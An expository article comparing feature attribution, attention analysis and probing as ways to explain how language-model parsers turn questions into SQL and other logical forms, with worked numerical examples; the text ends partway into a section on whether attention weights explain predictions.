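# Explaining how language models turn questions into database queries: attribution, attention and probing compared

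## What a language-model semantic parser does, and what there is to explain

A semantic parser turns a question in ordinary language into a logical form, which is a formal expression that a computer can run. In the most studied case, text-to-SQL, the logical form is a query in SQL, the usual language for databases that keep their data in tables. Such a parser lets people question a database without knowing SQL. There are many other kinds of logical form. *XSemPLR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought together datasets with eight kinds, including Prolog, Python and commands for a virtual assistant.

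The rules and scores of older parsers explained much of their output. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) describes parsers with a grammar in which each rule maps a phrase to a piece of logical form. For "What is the largest prime less than 10?", one rule maps "less than 10" to the interval below 10 and another maps "largest" to the function max. The chain of rules shows which words produced which part of the result. The scores are also easy to interpret. Liang's grammar includes a mistaken rule that maps "largest" to min. With a weight of +1 on the correct rule and −1 on the mistaken one, the correct reading gets a probability of e/(e + e⁻¹), about 0.88.

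A parser built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has no such list of grammar rules. It generates the query as a string, one piece at a time, by doing arithmetic on long vectors of numbers. In *Explaining Large Language Model-Based Neural Semantic Parsers*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observed that these models match or beat models designed specifically for structured output, and that nobody yet knew why. Explaining these parsers means recovering some of the information that the grammar used to provide.

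### One question, three logical forms

Shao and Nakashole (2024), in *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*, a study of the inside of one text-to-SQL parser, give the question "What is the average horsepower for all cars produced before 1980?" The correct SQL query is:

```
SELECT avg(horsepower) FROM cars_data WHERE year < 1980
```

The FROM clause names a table, the WHERE clause keeps the rows whose year is before 1980, and avg takes the mean of one column over those rows.

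SPARQL does the same work for data in the form of a graph. W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), the specification of the language, describes the underlying format as a directed graph with labels, so a car's horsepower is a labelled arrow from the car to a number. Over a graph with suitable labels, the question becomes:

```
SELECT (AVG(?h) AS ?mean)
WHERE { ?x a :Car ; :horsepower ?h ; :year ?y .
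        FILTER (?y < 1980) }
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and the database finds every combination of values that fits the pattern. *GraphQ IR* (Nie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) points out that variables, and operators such as `SELECT` and `WHERE`, are hard to match to any words in a question. This complicates explanation, because a method that divides credit among the question's words must still assign the credit for `SELECT` to some of them.

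Many older parsers produced expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. Plain first-order logic cannot express a count, as *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) notes, and lambda terms fill the gap. Liang writes "How many primes are less than 10?" as count(λx. prime(x) ∧ less(x, 10)), where λx picks out every x that meets the condition. On the same pattern, the car question is:

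```
avg( λx. car(x) ∧ less(year(x), 1980) ,  λx. horsepower(x) )
```

One function picks out the cars, and the other gives the number to average for each. A set of horsepower values would not work, because two cars with the same horsepower would count only once.

The three forms look different but give the same answer. *Spider4SSC & S2CLite* (2025) shows that such sets can be made in bulk by pairing 4,525 questions with queries in SQL, SPARQL and Cypher (another graph language), and keeping only those whose three queries return matching results. However, almost all work on explaining parsers concerns SQL.

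### The database as part of the input

The word "horsepower" appears in the question, but `year` and `cars_data` do not. The parser has to get them from the schema, the list of tables and columns in the database, and a language model needs that list as text. *UnifiedSKG* (2022), a framework that puts 21 tasks on structured data into one text-to-text format, writes the name of the database and then each table with its columns, with vertical bars between tables. With the question in front and most of the tables left out, the input looks like this:

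```
What is the average horsepower for all cars produced before 1980?
| car_1 | ... | car_makers : id , maker , fullname , country | ...
| cars_data : id , mpg , cylinders , edispl , horsepower , weight ,
accelerate , year
```

This is a linearised schema. The full version has six tables and 23 columns, which are called schema items. Some inputs also include a few stored values that match the question. For a question about cats and dogs, the string has `( cat , dog )` after the column `pettype`. The model receives no other table contents. Liang points out that one can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. Here the parser writes the query and the database computes the average, so an explanation of the parser concerns how it handles language and the schema, not facts about cars.

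Much of the evidence in text-to-SQL research comes from two datasets. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) pairs 10,181 questions with 5,693 distinct SQL queries over 200 databases from 138 domains. No database occurs in both the training and test sets, so a parser cannot succeed by memorising the schemas it trained on. BIRD, which Li, Hui and colleagues introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes. Its stored values are often messy, and 70.1% of its questions need a note on what the values mean, for example that "center" is `pos = C` in a basketball table. Both datasets were still in use in late 2025, when *Skeletons Matter* tested its parsers on them.

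### Linking, structure and placement

Turning a question into a query involves three jobs. One is schema linking, which means deciding which schema items the question refers to. This is easy for `horsepower`, but the parser has to infer `year` from "produced before 1980", and "cars" resembles the names of three tables, only one of which holds the numbers. Shao and Nakashole found that a rule that marked a column as relevant when its name exactly matched the text identified 46% of the relevant columns in Spider. Spider's column names also favor string matching, because Yu and colleagues rewrote short names such as `stu_id` as regular words, although abbreviations like `edispl` remain in the strings that parsers receive.

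The parser also has to choose the query's structure, or skeleton, which consists of its clauses, functions and operators with the schema items left blank, as in `SELECT avg(_) FROM _ WHERE _ < 1980`. *Type- and Content-Driven Synthesis of SQL Queries from Natural Language* (2017) describes SQLizer, a system whose parser produces only a skeleton, with an English hint for each unknown column. Its designers wanted a parser that did not need training on each database, and a skeleton contains no real column names.

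The parser then has to put the items in the right places. `SELECT avg(year) FROM cars_data WHERE horsepower < 1980` has the right items and structure, but `year` and `horsepower` are swapped. It still runs without error, and returns the average model year of, in effect, every car in the table.

Engineers have divided this work in different orders. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022) surveys parsers that output a rough sketch of the query and then fill its slots. In *Unveiling the Black Box of PLMs with Semantic Anchors*, Nie, Sun and colleagues (2022) divided it the other way. They trained the inner layers of a model to extract the schema items and to put them in their positions in the query. Nothing in the design of an ordinary language-model parser makes it do these jobs separately or in any particular order, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

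### Tokens, layers, hidden states and attention

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a name like `cars_data` may become several tokens. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in sequence. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for `year` depends only on the token itself (and, in some models, its position). In higher layers, it can also contain information from the question.

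That information travels by attention, the only part of a layer that connects one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads. For position i, a head computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j that it can read. The score comes mainly from the match between a "query" vector for i (no relation to a database query) and a "key" vector for j. The head then turns the scores into attention weights:

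αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The weights for position i add up to 1. The head mixes a "value" vector from each position in those proportions, transforms the result, and adds it to the vector already at position i. A weight of 0.7 from `year` to "before" means that the value vector at "before" made up 70% of the mix, but it does not show that the mix affected the SQL.

The output appears one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the input x and on the output so far. Nie, Sun and colleagues write the probability of a whole logical form y with k tokens as a product:

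p(y) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The car query has eleven tokens if every word and symbol counts as one. If each token had a probability of 0.95, the whole query would have a probability of only 0.57, so a single badly supported token matters a good deal. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each output token as a prediction with its own explanation. The influence of earlier output also needs explaining, because SQL's grammar makes a column name likely after `WHERE`, whatever the question was.

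UnifiedSKG and the studies by Rai and colleagues and by Shao and Nakashole use T5, an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the question and schema, and every token in them can attend to every other. Its decoder produces the query. Each decoder layer has self-attention over the query so far and cross-attention over the encoder's final hidden states. Shao and Nakashole analyzed T5-large, which has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. It was trained on Spider with prefix-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a few extra entries for the attention heads to attend to, in this case ten per attention module.

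Decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, process the question, schema and output as one sequence in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question comes first, the representations of the column names can include information from the question, but not the other way around. These models also have no cross-attention, so researchers have no separate channel between input and output to inspect.

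T5-large has 770 million parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of late 2026, which limits how far the evidence generalizes. Shao and Nakashole left out GPT-4 because their methods would need too much computation and because outsiders cannot access its internal states. They expect their findings to hold for other models that take in a sequence and produce a query token by token. But they tested only one architecture on one dataset, so that expectation so far rests on the similarity between the models.

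### What the methods measure

Suppose the parser has just produced `year` after `WHERE`. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it affected that output, for instance by deleting the word "before" and measuring how far the probability of `year` falls. Attention analysis uses the attention weights to try to trace where information moved inside the model. Probing tests what the hidden states contain, usually by training a small classifier on them, for example to predict from a column's vector whether that column belongs in the query.

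The answers may differ without any of them being wrong. A hidden state can contain information that the rest of the model never uses, so Shao and Nakashole followed probing with interventions, in which they changed hidden states and attention weights directly and observed the effect on the output.

An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Highlighting "produced before 1980" as the source of `year` is highly plausible. But if the parser tends to choose `year` in any WHERE clause with a four-digit number, the highlight on "produced" is unfaithful, and people who trust it will miss a pattern that will cause errors on other databases. The paper warns that a plausible but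 unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will rely on it.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness scores of explanations that language models wrote for their own answers on two benchmarks of inference and common sense. The sample was small, the paper urges caution, and neither benchmark involves parsing. Even a reliable correlation would not help much with individual errors. In one example from Rai and colleagues, the parser chose the column `hp` instead of the correct one, `horsepower`. A faithful explanation has to account for that mistake, and a reader cannot tell whether it does by checking only that the highlighted words look sensible.

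### What a formal output makes possible

Explanations of free text have no easy standard of correctness to work from. A query does, because a database can run it. Li and colleagues define execution accuracy over N questions as

EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ)

where Vₙ is the result of the correct query, V̂ₙ is the result of the parser's query, and the term is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. A researcher can therefore disable part of a parser and count how many queries still return the right result. The measure also accepts harmless variation: for whole-number years, `year <= 1979` is as good as `year < 1980`, though a comparison of the strings would reject it. It can err in the other direction, when a wrong query happens to return the right result on the database at hand.

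The tokens of a query also fall into types. Shao and Nakashole distinguish columns, tables, table aliases and syntax tokens (keywords and operators). In the car query, `horsepower` and `year` are columns, `cars_data` is a table, `1980` is a value copied from the question, and the rest is syntax. Researchers can therefore measure separately how damaging the model affects its choice of columns and its syntax, which would be much harder with an essay or a summary. The correct query also shows which columns are relevant to the question, since it contains those columns and no others. A dataset like Spider therefore provides thousands of labelled examples for testing a probe for schema linking.

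## Feature attribution: scoring input words by removal and by gradients

Most feature attribution methods were developed for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. They can also be applied to a parser because it chooses each output token from a fixed list. Rai and colleagues applied them to a T5 parser in this way.

Feature attribution tries to explain the probability of each output token yⱼ, P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), where x is the question and schema. The earlier output tokens stay fixed while the input changes. Scoring each part of the input for every output token gives a table with a row for each input part and a column for each output token. For the car query, the full table has 40 rows (eleven question words and 29 schema items) and eleven columns. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made a table of this kind for a translation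 system, in which the German "und" received most of its score from the English "and".

The output in the table can be one that the parser did not write. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that accepts any target string and scores the input against that string's log-probability. If a parser writes `hp` instead of the correct `horsepower`, a researcher can score both names at that position and compare which parts of the input favored each.

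### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one input at a time. If f(x) is the probability of the output token, the score of input i is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

This example uses invented numbers. The parser has written `SELECT avg(` and the next token is `horsepower`. Any of three inputs can be removed: the question word "horsepower" (Q), the column `horsepower` in the schema (C) and the question word "average" (A). The rest of the input stays in place.

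| Inputs present | none | Q | C | A | Q, C | Q, A | C, A | Q, C, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of `horsepower` | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Removing Q from the complete input lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.24, so Q scores 0.73. C scores 0.67 and A scores 0.02. These scores add up to 1.42, although the three inputs together raised the probability by only 0.95. The excess arises because Q and C have a joint effect. Q alone adds 0.28 and C alone adds 0.18, but together they add 0.93. Removing either one eliminates the joint effect, so leave-one-out counts all of it in both scores.

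Removal can also understate a word's importance. If a question mentions horsepower twice, removing either mention alone may change nothing, so both score close to zero.

### LIME

LIME removes many random combinations of inputs and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers of any kind, since it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. For a parser, the procedure is to draw random subsets of the input, run the parser on each, and record the probability of the chosen output token. LIME then finds the weights w that minimize

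Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − (w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)]²,  with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here zᵢ is 1 if input i is present in the subset z and 0 if it is absent, and D is the distance between the subset and the complete input. The factor π makes subsets closer to the complete input count for more, and σ sets how quickly a subset's influence declines with distance. The weight wᵢ is the score of input i. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the number of words with nonzero weights so that a person could read the result.

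The choice of σ affects the scores. With a very small σ, only the complete input and the three subsets with one input missing have any weight in the horsepower example. The linear model can match those four exactly, so its scores equal the leave-one-out scores. With a very large σ, all eight subsets count equally, and the scores become 0.51, 0.43 and 0.015. The linear model then fits poorly both when all three inputs are present and when all are absent. It predicts 0.85 for the complete input, where the parser gives 0.97, and about −0.10 when all three are absent, which is impossible for a probability.

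Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may be unfaithful when the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, and suggested reporting how well the explanation fits. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

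Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a set N of n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The second bracket is the rise in probability when i joins a subset S, and the first is the weight of that subset. An equivalent procedure is to add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the rise that each one brings. The horsepower example has six orders:

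| Order of adding | Rise from Q | Rise from C | Rise from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, C, A | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Q, A, C | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| C, Q, A | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| C, A, Q | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| A, Q, C | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| A, C, Q | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.508** | **0.428** | **0.013** |

The rises in each row add up to 0.95, so the averages do too. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores, plus a constant for the case where no inputs are present, must add up to the model's output. An absent input must score zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score must not fall.

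That result rules out many alternatives, but the scores are still incomplete. The averaging splits the joint effect of Q and C between them, so a parser in which the word added 0.508 and the column independently added 0.428 would receive the same scores, although it would work differently.

Running the parser on every subset of inputs is practical for three inputs, which have eight subsets, but not for the 40 inputs of the car question, which have about 1.1 trillion. Researchers therefore sample orders at random, which takes about 40 runs of the parser per order, or group inputs so that there are fewer subsets. One run with the output held fixed gives the probabilities of all eleven output tokens, so the same runs can fill every column of the table.

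Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates Shapley values with a regression like LIME's. It replaces LIME's distance weights with

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of inputs present and C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the complete input, which in practice means that the regression must match both exactly. With 15 inputs, a subset with one input has a weight of about 0.067, and a subset with seven has about 0.00004. Nearly empty inputs therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favors the nearly complete.

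With three inputs, the six intermediate subsets all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression is easy to do by hand. Each input starts with the average of its rise when it comes first and its rise when it comes last. Q gets (0.28 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.505, C gets 0.425 and A gets 0.010. These add up to 0.940, which is 0.010 too low, so the regression splits the difference equally among the inputs. The scores are again 0.508, 0.428 and 0.013.

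### LERG, a version for generated text

Scores based on plain probabilities are hard to compare across the columns of the table. Suppose that removing a word halves the probability of one output token from 0.98 to 0.49 and of another from 0.10 to 0.05. The first fall is almost ten times as large, although both tokens lost half of their support. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, addressed this with two methods that measure relative change. LERG_L fits a linear model as LIME does, but to the ratio

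P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) / P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where x̃ is the input with some parts removed. LERG_S follows the Shapley approach with logarithms, averaging over m sampled subsets that lack input i:

Φᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σ_x̃ [ log P(yⱼ | x̃ ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ]

In the horsepower example, using logarithms with the exact Shapley weights gives 2.08 for Q, 1.76 for C and 0.04 for A, which add up to log(0.97/0.02), or 3.88. Because a query's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, a researcher can also add up a row of the table to score an input's effect on the whole query. However, logarithms magnify changes among tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1, though only the second is likely to change the parser's output.

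Tuan and colleagues tested the methods on two dialogue models, using replies that people had actually given. In one test, they removed the top-scoring words and measured how much less predictable the reply became. LERG_S did 12.8% better than a comparable Shapley method, and LERG_L did 2.2% better than LIME. In another test, people saw only the top-scoring 20% of the words and had to pick the right reply from four. They chose correctly 56.0% of the time with LERG_S, 53.7% with the Shapley method, 46.4% with LIME and 36.2% with random words. With about 600 judgments per method, LERG_S's lead over the Shapley method could be due to chance, but the leads of both over LIME are too large for that. Rai and colleagues later found LERG_S the most faithful of the methods they compared on their parser.

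### Gradients and integrated gradients

Removal methods need many runs but no access to the inside of the model. Gradient methods need the model's weights and usually fewer runs. They work on embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the bottom of the stack. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if one number in an embedding changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for a token:

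φᵢ = Σ_d x_{i,d} · ∂F/∂x_{i,d}

F is the output to explain, such as the probability of `horsepower`, and d indexes the numbers in the embedding of token i. For a linear model without a constant term, these scores add up exactly to the output.

Neural networks are not linear, so a gradient can miss an input's effect, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is zero and x gets a score of zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. A similar problem arises when a parser is confident. When the probability p of a token comes from a softmax, its slope with respect to that token's own score is p(1 − p). This slope falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.03 at p = 0.97, so the gradients shrink as the evidence for the token gets stronger.

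Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat region by starting from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general and is called completeness:

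Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in output, so if they do not, the program used too few points.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both account for the whole change in output, but they can divide it differently among the inputs. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, Shapley values credit each number with half of the change. Integrated gradients credit all of it to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The difference matters for parsers because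 a column name and a matching question word may both be necessary for the output, as both numbers are in this example.

These methods can also be used on large models. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) offers both gradient methods in a tool for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Neither method can be used on closed models.

The more recent *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a baseline. It runs the model once on the real input and once with the chosen tokens masked, then makes one backward pass using the slope between each operation's values in the two runs. In the small example, that slope is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 again gives 1. The scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability between the two runs.

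One test compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about ten times as many parameters as T5-large. Removing the tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest lowered the response's score fastest on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, none of which involved SQL. An older method, FlashTrace, did better on the three tasks that required looking up several keys.

### Choosing a baseline

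A black image can serve as the baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used vectors of zeros, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Another option is the padding token, which fills up short inputs. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the padding vector is untrained, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. It recommends the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to replace with words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured the output at the mask and padding baselines, where it should ideally be near zero. For inputs of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding.

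Not every model has a mask token. Models that only predict the next token never learned to treat any token as missing information, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out. DeltaTrace uses the end-of-text token, which appears in such models' training data, but not as a blank in the middle of a question. Even for one model, integrated gradients has several settings to choose. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested eight versions, which differed in the baseline, the number of steps, and whether F was a probability or the score before conversion to one.

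For a parser, the most important choice is which part of the input to blank out. If only the question is blanked out and the schema stays, the scores measure what the question added. Suppose a parser writes `year` after `WHERE` with a probability of 0.90 for the full question and 0.88 for an empty one. By completeness, the scores of the question words add up to only 0.02. Individual words may still have large scores that cancel out, and a heat map that scales its colors to the largest score would make those words look decisive.

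### The words that triggered an older parser

The most detailed use of integrated gradients on a semantic parser predates language-model parsers. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues applied the method to Neural Programmer in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). Neural Programmer is a neural network that answers questions about a single table by choosing a sequence of four operators and the columns they apply to. It was trained on questions and answers, without correct programs. Mudrakarta and colleagues measured its accuracy as 33.5% on the validation set of WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables.

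The baseline was an empty question with the same table. In one example, the question was "which nation earned the most gold medals?" and the parser chose the operator "first", which takes the first row. For that choice, "gold" scored 0.98, "most" scored −0.62 and "nation" scored −0.42. A separate input that recorded matches between the question and the column names scored 1.96. The scores of all inputs, including those not listed here, add up to 0.99, which is consistent with the operator's probability rising from about 0 at the baseline to about 1 with the full question.

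The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of medals. With an empty question, the parser chose "max", the more sensible operator, but the full question led it to choose "first" instead. The researchers then ran the parser on perturbed tables to see how much it depended on row order, and accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

Across the dataset, they listed the words that most often scored highly for each operator. "Most" and "largest" triggered "max", as one would hope. But "many" was among the triggers for "prev", the operator for the previous row, and "not" was among those for "next", "last" and "min". They then built phrases out of these irrelevant triggers and attached them to the questions:

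| Added phrase | Accuracy, phrase after question | Accuracy, phrase before question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| in not many words | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| if its all the same | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| one way or another | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| do you know (control) | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| please answer (control) | 30.7% | 32.3% |

Together, the four trigger phrases reduced accuracy to 3.3%, and the two control phrases, which contain words with low scores, reduced it to 27.1%. Those totals are not quite comparable because there were twice as many trigger phrases, but every trigger phrase lowered accuracy far more than either control. This is good evidence that the scores identified words the parser responded to. Deleting words such as "at" and "the" also lowered accuracy, to 28.5%. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", "at" had triggered "next", and deleting "at" made the answer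 wrong.

The table itself had a strong influence. On average, 36.9% of the operators the parser selected were the same as those it selected for an empty question. Neural Programmer is much weaker than current parsers, so these figures don't apply to them. Researchers can still apply the procedure to current parsers by using the scores to predict which edits that should be harmless will cause errors, making those edits, and comparing the damage with that from control edits.

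### Checking where a WHERE value ends

Zhang (2025), in *The Interpretability Analysis of the Model Can Bring Improvements*, used LIME to correct a parser's output. The parser combines models based on BERT and SpanBERT, and handles WikiSQL, a dataset of simple questions about single tables. It predicts each WHERE condition as a column, an operator and a value, but often includes too many or too few words in the value. A common check is to run the query and reject it if the result is empty, but this fails when an empty result is correct.

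Zhang's method applies LIME to the classifier that decides whether the question sets a condition on a given column. Words and phrases that raise the classifier's probability are more likely to belong to the value:

| Column | Value first predicted | Its score | Alternative | Its score | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `driver` | Ralf Schumacher racing | 0.0846 | Ralf Schumacher | 0.2493 | Ralf Schumacher |
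| `Location` | Kabul | 0.3937 | Kabul area | 0.5722 | Kabul area |
| `stage` | 1986 | −0.0006 | 16 | 0.1036 | 16 |

In the first row, "racing" alone has a score of −0.3376, while "ralf" has 0.1526 and "schumacher" has 0.1618. In the third row, running the query would not have exposed the mistake, because the queried table contains stages numbered below 1986.

The weights measure how much each word supports the column, which is only indirect evidence about the value. In the third question, the column name "stage" scored highest, at 0.4059, so the method works only if it is restricted to candidate values. "Area" probably helped in the second question because it suggests a location, and it might do so even in a question where the stored value was just "Kabul". The complete system returned the right result for 93.0% of test questions, against 92.7% for the best earlier system in the comparison.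 It also included several other improvements, so the comparison does not isolate LIME's contribution.

### Unnatural inputs

Removing a word creates an input unlike any in the parser's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shows why this matters, using a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and subtracts the new output from the old one. But the classifier never saw the mask token in training, so its output for that token depends largely on chance factors such as the random initialization. Each score therefore partly reflects chance, although readers expect it to reflect only what the model learned.

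One remedy is to also train the model on copies of its inputs that keep only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six text classification datasets. Retraining a large parser this way would take a lot of computation, and the explanations would describe the retrained parser instead of the one already in use.

An easier precaution is to measure how much the output changes under edits that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that models may react to any change in a prompt, so an effect means little unless it exceeds the effect of harmless edits. Mudrakarta and colleagues used their control phrases for this purpose. For the car question, a researcher could replace "for all cars" with "of all cars" or list the columns in a different order.

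Researchers can also replace words with natural alternatives. Miglani and colleagues advise replacing a city with another city, and treating connected tokens as a unit. By the same logic, a researcher should not delete only one fragment of `cars_data`. However, replacing a word tests less than deleting it. Changing "before" to "after" ought to turn `<` into `>` and leave `year` alone, so "before" would score close to zero for `year` even if the parser had used it to find that column. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical changes to the input, because masking and replacement can give different results.

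Deleting a schema item can change which query is correct. An input without the column `horsepower` is natural, but it describes a different database, for which the original query would be wrong. A good parser should then stop writing `horsepower`. A high score for the column may therefore show only that the parser follows the schema. It does not show how the parser connected the column to the question.

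### Influence that passes through earlier output

In the horsepower example, "average" scored only 0.013, partly because `SELECT avg(` was already fixed. The word may have caused the parser to write `avg`, which may have made a numeric column more likely, but that influence does not appear in the table's column for `horsepower`. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) criticizes existing methods for discarding this kind of influence.

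The CAGE method scores earlier output tokens as well as the input. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each output token add up to 1. It then follows every path back to the input, multiplies the scores along each path, and adds up the products. If A is the matrix of scaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scaled scores for the output token `horsepower` are 0.42 for the question word "horsepower", 0.35 for the column, 0.01 for "average" and 0.22 for the earlier output token `avg`, and that the scores for `avg` are 0.90 for "average" and 0.10 for "horsepower". The total for "average" is then 0.01 + 0.22 × 0.90, or about 0.21. The total for "horsepower" rises to about 0.44, the column stays at 0.35, and the three totals again add up to 1.

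Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% on measures of attribution quality, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step tasks. The method's drawbacks are that it loses evidence against a token, such as the −0.62 for "most" in the medal question, and assumes that influence passes along the paths in simple proportions.

Scoring the whole query at once, as DeltaTrace can, is a partial solution. The score for "average" then includes its effect on `avg`, but does not show whether `avg` affected the choice of column. Letting the parser write a new query after each removal would capture the full effect. But without "average" the parser might write `SELECT horsepower`, and the two queries would no longer match token by token, so the score table would lose its columns.

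## Attention weights as evidence of which columns the parser uses

A parser computes attention weights on every input, so a researcher can get them all from a single run, without deleting words or choosing a baseline. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether these weights explain a model's output, but most of their experiments did not involve parsers.

### Turning many weights into one score

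The score sᵢⱼ used to compute an attention weight is usually qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where qᵢ is the query vector at position i, kⱼ is the key vector at position j, and d is the number of entries in each. Every head has its own vectors and therefore its own weights. T5-large has 16 heads in each of its 24 encoder layers, so its encoder alone has 384 different weights from `year` to "before".

Scoring a column requires several choices, including which direction of attention to use. Weights from the column to the question show how much the question contributed to the column's vector. Weights to the column from the position that produces the next token show how much the column contributed to that position's vector.

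Another choice is whether to average over heads. If one head in a layer gives a column a weight of 0.70 and the other 15 give it 0.01, the average is 0.05, which hides the high weight. Using a single head avoids this, but with 384 to choose from, some will probably give high weights to sensible columns by chance on a small set of questions. A researcher should therefore choose the head on one set of questions and test it on another.

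Column names with several tokens also need a rule for combining the weights. Suppose `year` is one token with a weight of 0.06 and `accelerate` is three tokens with weights of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Adding the weights puts `accelerate` ahead, at 0.09. Taking the mean (0.03) or only the first token (0.04) puts `year` ahead. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnLink*, compared these rules in a method that ranks columns by attention. For all three language models they tested, the mean worked best and the first token worst, though the gap was never more than four points out of 100.

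### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and a different set of weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both conditions on ten datasets, mostly for text classification, using a recurrent network (an older design that reads text word by word) with a single attention layer.

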